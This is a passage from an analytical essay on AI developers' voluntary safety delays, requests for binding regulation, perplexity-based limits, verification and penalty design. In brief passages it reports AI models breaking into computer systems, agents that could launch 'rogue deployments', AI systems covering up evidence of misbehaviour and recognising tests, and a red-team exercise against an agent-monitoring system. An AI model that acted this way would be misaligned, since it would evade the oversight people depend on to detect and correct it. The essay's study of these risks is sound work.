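Amodei's and Lifland's estimates measure different things. A six-week delay can hurt a company whose rivals are only months behind, but do little to postpone dangerous AI. The company's loss matters most to the shared-interest argument because it shows how much a developer will give up. Everyone else's concern is how much safer the delay makes them.

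Even the cost to the company is hard to judge. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay. Investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a disaster, though one day's trading proves little and the same essay contained other proposals.

### Competition, evidence or public pressure

The main retreats came between February 2025 and February 2026, and the delays between April and November 2026. Competition explains the retreats well, since Google and Anthropic both cited it and OpenAI based its exception on it. But competition can't explain why restraint increased afterwards, because the race was at least as close in 2026 as in 2025.

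| Decision in 2026 | Length | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted release of Mythos Preview | About two months until a similar model was on general sale | The model's hacking ability |
| OpenAI's training pause | Two weeks for some models, longer for its largest run | The Hugging Face break-in and tests of Astra |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | A successor came out the month after the planned release | Failed alignment tests |
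| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks | Concern about theft and alignment, without an incident |

New evidence of danger is the best explanation for the restricted release of Mythos Preview, which came months before the Hugging Face break-in. Such evidence probably also explains much of the later restraint. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that this was one of two things that had persuaded him to slow down. For OpenAI's pause, evidence and public pressure arrived together, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. No incident prompted Anthropic's delay in November, but politicians were discussing new restrictions by then, and the company wanted to show that its own proposals were workable.

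The evidence is also biased, because companies publicise the models they hold back and have little reason to mention the limits they stretch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the short term, and sometimes doesn't. The same is probably true of OpenAI.

These developers have shown that they will wait for weeks, or a couple of months, when they can see a danger in their own models and expect to fix it. No company lost its place at the frontier because of these delays. The harder case is a developer that needs a year or more to make its next model safe while its rivals continue. In its current policy, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations its other promises don't cover. Amodei has gone a little further and written that the company would stop if it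 came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But neither statement gives a threshold, so outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had kept its word.

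## Developers who ask to be bound by outside rules

A company that writes its own safety limits can rewrite them, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all done. People at these companies have also asked governments to set limits that the companies couldn't rewrite. These requests are strange if the shared-interest argument is right, because a developer that would keep a red line anyway gains nothing from a law requiring it to, and has to pay for the audits.

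A developer that asks for a rule seems to admit that its own interest in avoiding catastrophe isn't enough, but its reasons for asking matter. If it distrusts its rivals or expects to give in to pressure later, the request counts against the shared-interest argument. If it wants to keep out new competitors or look responsible, the request is little evidence about whether that interest is enough. Even a sincere request counts only against the claim that red lines are redundant, because in an assurance game, a developer that is willing to hold back may still need a rule to be confident that the others will too.

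### Binding oneself and binding everyone

The classic example of a commitment device comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast. This keeps him from acting on a wish he knows he will have. Managers who expect investors to press them for an early launch might want a similar constraint, but a company policy doesn't provide one if they can amend it themselves.

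The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about how binding oneself affects other people. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so an enemy who sees the fire has less reason to attack in the hope that the army will retreat.

Whether a developer gains by binding only itself depends on the game. In the earlier payoffs, joint restraint is worth 4 to each developer. In the assurance game, one developer can secure that outcome by visibly and irrevocably committing to hold back, because its rival then gets 4 by holding back and only 3 by racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival gets 5 by racing, which leaves the committed developer with 0. A rule that binds both gives each 4 in either game.

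Schelling also wrote about rules of this kind in a 1973 essay, where he quoted an ice hockey player who thought it was foolish to play without a helmet but went without one because the other players did. The player said nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players in 1979.

AI developers have mostly asked for something like the helmet rule, which would bind all of them. A developer that wants this but won't bind itself alone may think it is in a prisoner's dilemma. It may also think that its rivals wouldn't believe its commitment, or that one of them would race no matter what the others did.

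### Licences in 2023

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also called for safety standards and independent audits. As an example of a standard, he suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape, one of the behaviours that red lines most often forbid.

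Six days later, Altman and two other founders of OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*. They suggested an international inspection body and an agreed limit on how fast the most capable AI could improve each year. They also wanted companies and open-source projects below a high threshold to be exempt from licences and audits.

Congress passed no licensing law. Instead, seven companies made voluntary promises to the White House about testing and security in July 2023. The binding part of the American response was an executive order that October, which required developers to report their largest training runs to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

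### A request from 1,171 employees

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signatories are unusually senior and include Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI (Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao), and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. They say that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. This contradicts the claim that red lines are redundant, and the signatories are in a good position to know how strong that pressure is. Zhao signed even though his chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes a coordinated slowdown.

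The employees asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown, and the statement did not bind them or their employers. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. Common knowledge is useful in an assurance game because developers can start racing simply because they suspect that others will.

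### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei proposed a plan with different demands on different parties:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives outside experts ongoing access so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic bound itself to this step alone and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
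3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

When he published, only the first step was binding, and only on Anthropic. It was still a sensible place to start, because being watched burdens a developer much less than slowing down alone, and rivals can't rely on a promise to slow down unless somebody can check it.

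Altman also called for developers to coordinate. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman and Pachocki have both said no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. That position is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own framework, which makes an exception when rivals are careless. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejected an industry-wide slowdown.

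### An accord that Trump called "morally binding"

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the signatories and describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
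- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- A committee of independent directors receives all the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The text acknowledges that laws may eventually make sense, but it creates no regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that the agreement was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves.

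Amodei and David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, understood the accord very differently. According to Basu, Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg and Huang could sign alongside Amodei because the four layers cover how models are checked and don't limit how capable a model may be or how quickly a company may build the next one. In Downs and colleagues' terms for treaties, the accord probably has little depth, though it might have more at companies that had no outside auditor before, if they keep their word.

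It also lacks most of what made self-policing work in nuclear power, above all a regulator able to shut a plant down.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), from The Next Web, reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

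Requiring proof of imminent catastrophe takes the burden of proof off developers, who the Beijing scientists thought should carry it. That proof would also be hard to produce in time. Anthropic's own researchers had found their tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons inconclusive, and a government lawyer would know less than they did.

In November, Amodei published an outline for legislation with five parts. Developers would have to assess risks, let others test and audit their models, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also cap the speed of development, to keep AI from completely taking over its own improvement, and set a pace for frontier development as a whole. The last two parts would restrict the leading developers far more than a right to go to court in an emergency would. But he calls it an early outline, and it is not yet a bill that Congress could pass.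 So far it binds only Anthropic, through first steps such as the 14-day waiting period, which the company says it hopes to formalise over time.

### What Pachocki proposed

Jakub Pachocki made the most technical of these proposals on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argued that developers should measure their progress in the same way and agree on common limits.

A developer trains a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, the developer then rewards the model for good results, such as a program that works. Perplexity measures how well the pretrained model predicts text it has not seen before.

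Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the token that came next a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, which is 0 when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. Log-perplexity is the average loss per token over the whole text, and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

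OpenAI had never published these scores for its own models before. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, picks out three of them:

| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A recent OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects new transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

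The percentages assume natural logarithms, and "typical" means the geometric average. Stanciuc notes that the drops, though they look small, came first with fluent conversation, then with expert-level hacking, and most recently with results on open problems in mathematics.

Pachocki does not know what abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and he thinks developers may not be testing for them. He also expects today's main ways of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable, and models to get better at recognising tests. He therefore wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and how to attack one another's safety cases, before anyone uses the models.

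The limits would come on top of this. Developers would commit to not crossing a certain level until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Stanciuc's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Developers could then continue to the next limit, which would have its own milestone. Stanciuc points out that he gives neither a first limit nor a date. He expects surprises between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't say that the limit should be there.

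There may not be much time to decide. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that log-perplexity scores for 13 OpenAI models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, a developer would get from 0.76 to Pachocki's range in roughly five to six months, instead of about three years at the older rate. The acceleration may be partly an artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects, because OpenAI used a small set of test data from its own code.

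None of this is binding yet. But Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the scores shows competitors where OpenAI stands, so publishing them involved some sacrifice, which Aumann's promises did not.

### One word, several tokens

Within hours, Manheim (2026) objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that companies can't compare these loss scores directly. Each company divides text into tokens differently, and Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so Anthropic's models get a lower loss per token without being any better.

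Suppose two companies have equally good models, each with a total loss of 90 on the same page. One company divides the page into 100 tokens, so its model scores 0.90 per token. The other divides it into 135, so its model scores 0.67 and seems to have already passed Pachocki's range. A limit on the raw score would stop only the second company.

Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct this. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that adjustment was easy and that the company hadn't made a specific proposal. Manheim thought that a company trying in good faith to set a common rule would itself explain why the rule needed adjusting to be fair.

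His objection is right about the raw numbers but doesn't defeat the idea. Getting developers to test their models on the same text is a harder problem, and the correction doesn't solve it. OpenAI used its own code, which it is unlikely to give to Anthropic, and a model trained on similar code has an advantage. An independent body could keep a secret collection of texts and run the tests itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks scores are useful even if they can't be compared across companies at first, because they still show how fast each company is moving. That is enough for a warning system, but a limit that applies to all companies requires scores that can be compared.

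### What a limit on pretraining would miss

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic to OpenAI's proposal on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own pretraining curve in return, but saw three problems with basing a limit on loss. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives his figures.

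Loss doesn't reflect the capability gained through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Developers could cheat by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as good, with little effort or expense.

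The limit could make development more dangerous. If companies can't improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, where Kaplan sees a greater risk that models learn to pursue the wrong things. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some of the recent incidents.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to another of Anthropic's worries, that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods and then leap ahead as soon as the limit rose. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, makes a similar point and prefers caps on computing power. He also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume, which is a problem for any scheme that depends on a milestone. Developers might, for example, build a successor to today's monitors and still not know whether it catches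 a model that hides its intentions.

Kaplan would keep loss as one of several measures, along with a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A set of measures would be harder to game but also harder to agree on, since a company about to be stopped would have more to dispute.

Still, the exchange is mildly encouraging. One company revealed something that helped its rivals, and its closest competitor did the same within two weeks. Fixed pairs in the coordination experiments built trust in a similar way.

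### Why a company might ask for rules

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described a common coalition behind regulation as "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the same bans because their legal competitors had to close for the day.

Since 2023, critics have suspected AI companies of supporting regulation for commercial gain. That year, the computer scientist Andrew Ng accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Regulation can burden smaller competitors more, since an audit that costs $50 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Amodei mentions that people accuse Anthropic of "regulatory capture",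 or bending regulation to serve the industry.

A company's motive is invisible, but each motive predicts somewhat different behaviour:

| Main motive | Rule the company should prefer | What it should do when legislators write a real bill |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance about rivals | Strict checks and limits on every leading developer, itself included | Support the bill, even at the cost of part of its lead |
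| Protection from newcomers | Licences and audits that small companies can't afford | Support the expensive parts and resist limits on the leaders |
| Reputation | General principles, announced when the public is worried | Find fault with it or stay silent |

A desire to keep out newcomers does not explain the 2026 proposals well, because a limit on the most capable models stops the leaders first and gives everyone behind them time to catch up. A company that wanted to shut out start-ups would ask for nearly the opposite, rules with a low threshold and expensive paperwork. Even in 2023, OpenAI's founders proposed exempting smaller projects.

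A limit could protect the leaders from each other. If they all slow down together, they keep their positions and spend less on chips. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company in an assurance game would want this, but so would a cartel. The details of the rule would help distinguish the two. A cartel would want the limit to apply to followers as well, so that nobody could catch up, and it would have no use for outside evaluators. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days applies to models that advance the frontier, so it would shorten the leader's lead.

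### What companies did when the bills were real

It is harder to rule out that developers ask for regulation to improve their reputation, and OpenAI's record gives some support to this explanation. Eight days after asking a Senate committee to require licences for AI, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's AI Act, but he took this back two days later. Time magazine then reported that the company had lobbied to weaken the act. In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for models costing more than $100 million to train. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release AI would be disastrous. Greg Brockman, who signed the White House accord for OpenAI, has helped fund a political group that campaigns against strict state rules.

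A sincere supporter of licences can reasonably dislike a particular bill, and OpenAI argued that a state like California was the wrong level of government to act. But a company that badly wanted assurance should have found something to support in three years.

Anthropic's record is better but mixed. It asked for changes to SB 1047 and then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. A year later, Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53, which became law and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. The leaked bill is the most revealing evidence because Anthropic didn't expect the public to read it. Safety advocates thought it asked for less than Congress was already considering, though Anthropic may have asked only for what it thought could pass. The wish to override state laws fits a company that wants fewer rules at least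 as well as one that wants assurance.

The employees' statement is harder to explain as public relations. Their employers didn't need it, and many of the signatories own shares that could lose value if AI development slowed. Concern for reputation can also reinforce sincerity, since a company that has publicly asked for a rule will be embarrassed to fight one.

Better evidence would come from choices that cost a company something:

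- A developer that wants assurance should go on asking for limits when it has just taken the lead, and also when it has fallen behind.
- It should accept a measure by which it would be the first to stop.
- It should lobby in private for the same rules that it praises in public.
- It should be willing to sign a contract that takes effect only once all its main rivals have signed. This would cost it almost nothing if they refused, so a refusal of its own would be hard to excuse.

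Yandle's story also suggests that motives matter less than they seem to. Closing the saloons on Sundays had the same effect on drinkers no matter who asked for it. People who want to know whether a red line would make AI safer can study its text, especially the clauses the companies wrote themselves.

### Why rivals can't simply sign a contract

A contract among rivals raises a problem under American antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products is a fairly obvious restraint.

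Good intentions may not make an agreement between competitors legal. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society whose code of ethics banned competitive bidding. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would design unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether this was true, because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good, and an industry that wants an exception has to ask Congress.

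One reason antitrust law is so strict is that outsiders can find it hard to tell whether an agreement among rivals to go slowly protects the public or harms it. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution-control equipment. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination between developers "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. The White House accord doesn't provide that support, because a president's signature on a voluntary pledge doesn't change the Sherman Act's antitrust rules. Meetings about testing standards are probably legally safe, but an agreement on when to stop training is much riskier.

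However, companies are generally free to lobby together for a law. So developers who ask the government for a common limit, instead of agreeing on one themselves, may be doing so because it is the only clearly legal route. Their request doesn't prove that they would hold back only if forced to.

Developers can also adopt the same limit separately. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal this way, with developers using the measure "individually" and each committing to the common limits. Companies that behave alike without an agreement normally don't break the law, but any of them could then drop its limit without breaking a contract, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

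## What a red line adds where interests partly align

Developers can easily drop limits they adopt separately. Critics argue that a signed agreement would be no better, because developers who would keep the limits anyway don't need it, and those who gain by crossing them will do so even after signing.

If a developer is willing to hold back only when it trusts its rivals to do the same, an agreement can help even if nobody punishes violations. If it would gain only a little by crossing the red line, a fairly small penalty can be enough to deter it.

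### One stopping point out of many

Suppose two developers both want to stop before AI improves itself out of control. One thinks this means people must approve every experiment, and the other thinks it means people must write some of the code. Each keeps to its own limit but sees its rival break that limit, so the two could end up racing even though both are holding back.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described how people solve such problems without talking. He asked 42 people to name heads or tails, telling them they would win only if their partner named the same side, and 36 chose heads. He asked others where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without a prior arrangement. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. A **focal point** is an option, like these, that people choose because they expect one another to choose it.

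Schelling thought limits in war worked similarly. Two armies can settle on using no poison gas without discussing it, but "some gas" leaves them guessing how much, where and against whom. A limit of zero has the same advantage for AI, where "no copying to outside computers without permission" is a more obvious place to stop than "not too much copying."

Other limits have no obvious stopping point. On the scale that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed, a developer could stop at a log-perplexity of 0.72, 0.70 or 0.69 with about equal reason. An agreement can make one of these numbers the focal point, much as Swedish law did for the right-hand side of the road. But the number easiest to agree on may not be safe. If the danger begins at 0.72, developers could still settle on 0.70 because it is a round number.

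### Why private assurances can fall short

An agreement can also create common knowledge, which John Schulman gave as his reason for signing the employees' statement in July. Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 paper *The Electronic Mail Game* shows why common knowledge might be needed. His game can be adapted to two developers, A and B, who normally face a prisoner's dilemma and race. Occasionally A discovers a danger so large that they are in the assurance game instead, where each should hold back if it is more than 2/3 confident that the other will. A's computer then sends B a private message. B's computer confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange.

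1. If B hears nothing, A has probably found nothing, so B races.
2. If A sends a message and gets no confirmation, either the message or the confirmation got lost. The message is slightly more likely, because B sends a confirmation only if the message arrives. A therefore thinks there is less than a 50% chance that B knows, and races.
3. If B confirms the message and hears nothing more, its confirmation has probably got lost. In that case A is racing, as in step 2, so B races too.

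The same reasoning applies after any number of confirmations. Each developer can know about the danger, know that the other knows, and still race.

Real executives would probably trust each other after two or three rounds of this reasoning. But their initial doubt is realistic, since after a private remark between two chief executives, neither is sure how much the other will rely on it. A public signing removes that doubt because all the parties see one another sign. Everyone can also see who is missing, as Google and Meta were from the Paris declaration.

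A signature is still only a promise, so Aumann's objection applies to it. A developer that plans to race would also like its rivals to sign. But after signing, everyone knows what each party has promised, so a later breach is harder to pass off as a misunderstanding.

### A crossing that others can notice

A line also has to be precise enough for others to notice when someone crosses it. This can be hard to tell even with a numerical threshold, such as Anthropic's for automated AI research, which is a doubling in the speed of AI progress. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration below that level. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version expressed less confidence, with a central estimate just below two and the comment that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

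METR, which read the private version, later made its own estimate, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's main capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. So even honest experts with inside access couldn't be sure which side of the line the company was on. This problem may get worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

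A red line that forbids a model from entering a computer system without the owner's permission gives outsiders a way to notice a crossing, because there is a victim and often a log. A red line on the speed of research gives them no such evidence, so a crossing is much harder to detect.

### What a clean inspection is worth

Inspections can raise developers' confidence in each other even if they are unreliable. In the assurance game, each of the two developers is 60% sure that the other will hold back but needs to be more than 2/3 sure, so both race. Suppose an inspector examines the rival before the developer decides, and that the inspector catches a racing company half the time and never accuses an innocent one. If the inspector finds nothing, the developer can be 75% sure that its rival will hold back, which is enough for it to hold back too.

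Out of 100 such rivals, 60 hold back and pass the inspection. The other 40 race, and 20 of them also pass. A rival that passes therefore has a 75% chance (60/80) of being one that holds back, which is enough. Catching slightly more than a quarter of the racers would also be enough.

In a prisoner's dilemma, where reassurance doesn't help, inspections matter because nobody can punish a breach without discovering it.

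### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are the most thorough check in use in 2026. They can watch a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to employees, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that outsiders who test only the public product can see how a model behaves but not how its developer trained it.

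According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that by October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices.

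The public saw much less than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable and hard to get around, because the evidence that would best reassure a rival might also help it catch up. A clear red line would help, because the rival would need to know only whether the developer had stayed behind the line, and an evaluator could report that without publishing the evidence.

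The rival would then have to trust the evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic directly pays Accenture, its other main evaluator, and that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic agrees that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. There are also no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

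Evaluators who take no money from a company can still depend on its goodwill. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them very hard to stop. Any of the companies could have left the trial silently before approving the release of its information, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. Developers who rely on one another's restraint would need withdrawals to be public and results to be comparable.

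METR has still criticised its hosts. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

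Embedded evaluators do little to reassure a rival country. Wagman notes that they check what happens inside a laboratory, but the Chinese government would still wonder whether an American company was continuing in secret, and the US government would wonder the same about China.

### Incident reports and the hotline

Incident reporting catches some of what evaluators miss, because the victim of a break-in can report it even if the developer doesn't. It works badly when crossing a red line harms nobody outside the company or goes unnoticed. Anthropic took about seven months to find the break-in its model had committed in January. Records of what AI agents do may also become unreliable. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that developers should protect the tools that make these records as carefully as critical security systems.

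The United States and China announced their AI hotline in September, after Xi Jinping visited Washington. Dominican Republic Post's *What’s the US–China AI ‘hotline’* (2026) reports that American officials had described it beforehand as a "notification mechanism" for serious incidents. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that officials had discussed sharing information about risks and giving each other early warnings.

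ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House wrote of a channel for "SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese State Council wrote of "AI incidents". Neither phrase defines an incident, and the governments may not yet agree on more basic terms. Before the talks, an analyst quoted in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* expected them to start with the definition of a frontier AI model.

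If runaway American AI agents broke into Chinese power stations, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick call over the hotline could help prevent that misunderstanding. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. But a hotline carries only what one government knows and chooses to tell the other, and a government that has broken a promise will probably not call. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) also note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit produced no formal AI agreement for the two countries to check.

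### Counting chips

If the two countries did sign an agreement, inspectors could visit data centres, count the AI chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could start immediately if inspectors were allowed in. They propose tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, which are hard to find. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors would have fewer places to watch.

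An inspector who knows where the chips are still needs to check what they are used for. The inspector could ask for a record of the work done on each chip and repeat part of it to see whether the results match, but both countries would have to trust the computers used for the repeat. A simpler method is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. Each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups couldn't easily be combined to train a large model.

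Scher and Thiergart expect most technical methods to need years of development. They share Katzke and Futerman's worries about scattered training sites and more efficient methods. They consider whistleblowers and interviews, which need no new technology, likely to be effective.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Dangerous behaviour during training, and broken company promises | Projects hidden from them, models that deceive them, and companies that don't let them in |
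| Incident reports | Harm that reaches outsiders | Crossings that stay inside the company or that nobody notices |
| The US–China hotline | Nothing by itself; it passes on what a government chooses to share | Anything a government doesn't know or wants to hide |
| Data centre inspections | Declared chips that go missing and, with further methods, large training runs | Secret sites, and what the trained models can do |

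### How large a penalty has to be

In the prisoner's dilemma discussed earlier, each developer gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and its rival gets 0. Suppose any developer that races also faces an expected penalty *f*, the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability of getting caught.

- If the rival holds back, racing now pays 5 − *f* instead of 5. Holding back pays 4, so it is better once *f* is more than 1.
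- If the rival races, racing pays 2 − *f* and holding back pays 0. Holding back is better once *f* is more than 2.

An expected penalty *f* between 1 and 2 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If the rival holds back with probability *q*, a developer's expected payoff is 4*q* from holding back and 3*q* + 2 − *f* from racing, so it should hold back when *q* is more than 2 − *f*. A larger penalty therefore reduces the trust a developer needs in its rival. At an expected penalty of 1.2, it must be more than 80% confident that the rival will hold back, and at 1.8, more than 20%.

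With a penalty of 5, the results depend on the chance of detection:

| Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | Below 1 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 20% to 40% | 1 to 2 | Hold back if sufficiently confident that the rival will |
| Above 40% | Above 2 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

The penalty can be small compared with the harm. A developer that races against a restrained rival gains 1, while the rival loses 4. The expected penalty only has to exceed 1 to deter the developer.

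In an earlier example, a developer expected to gain a net $9 billion by releasing a model without a safeguard, and to cause $100 billion of expected harm. If the developer has a 30% chance of getting caught, a fine of slightly more than $30 billion, about 3% of its value, would deter it. The same fine wouldn't deter a start-up worth $5 billion, because even if it lost everything when caught, its expected loss would be only $1.5 billion.

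False accusations weaken a penalty because they also punish developers who hold back. If inspectors wrongly accuse a restrained developer 10% of the time, a penalty of 5 lowers its payoff by 0.5 on average. The chance of catching a racer then has to be above 30% instead of 20%, or above 50% instead of 40%. This is another reason to define the line clearly. With estimates as uncertain as METR's, a regulator that fined every company with an estimated factor above 2 would sometimes fine one whose true factor was below 2.

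Governments already have ways to hurt a developer. The Washington Examiner reports that the Trump administration pressured Anthropic to disable access to two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. A company that makes its money by selling access could lose more from a month without its best products than from most fines. Rivals can also punish a breach by resuming the race, as in the repeated games discussed earlier, though resuming it makes the catastrophe more likely.

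### What critics can say in reply

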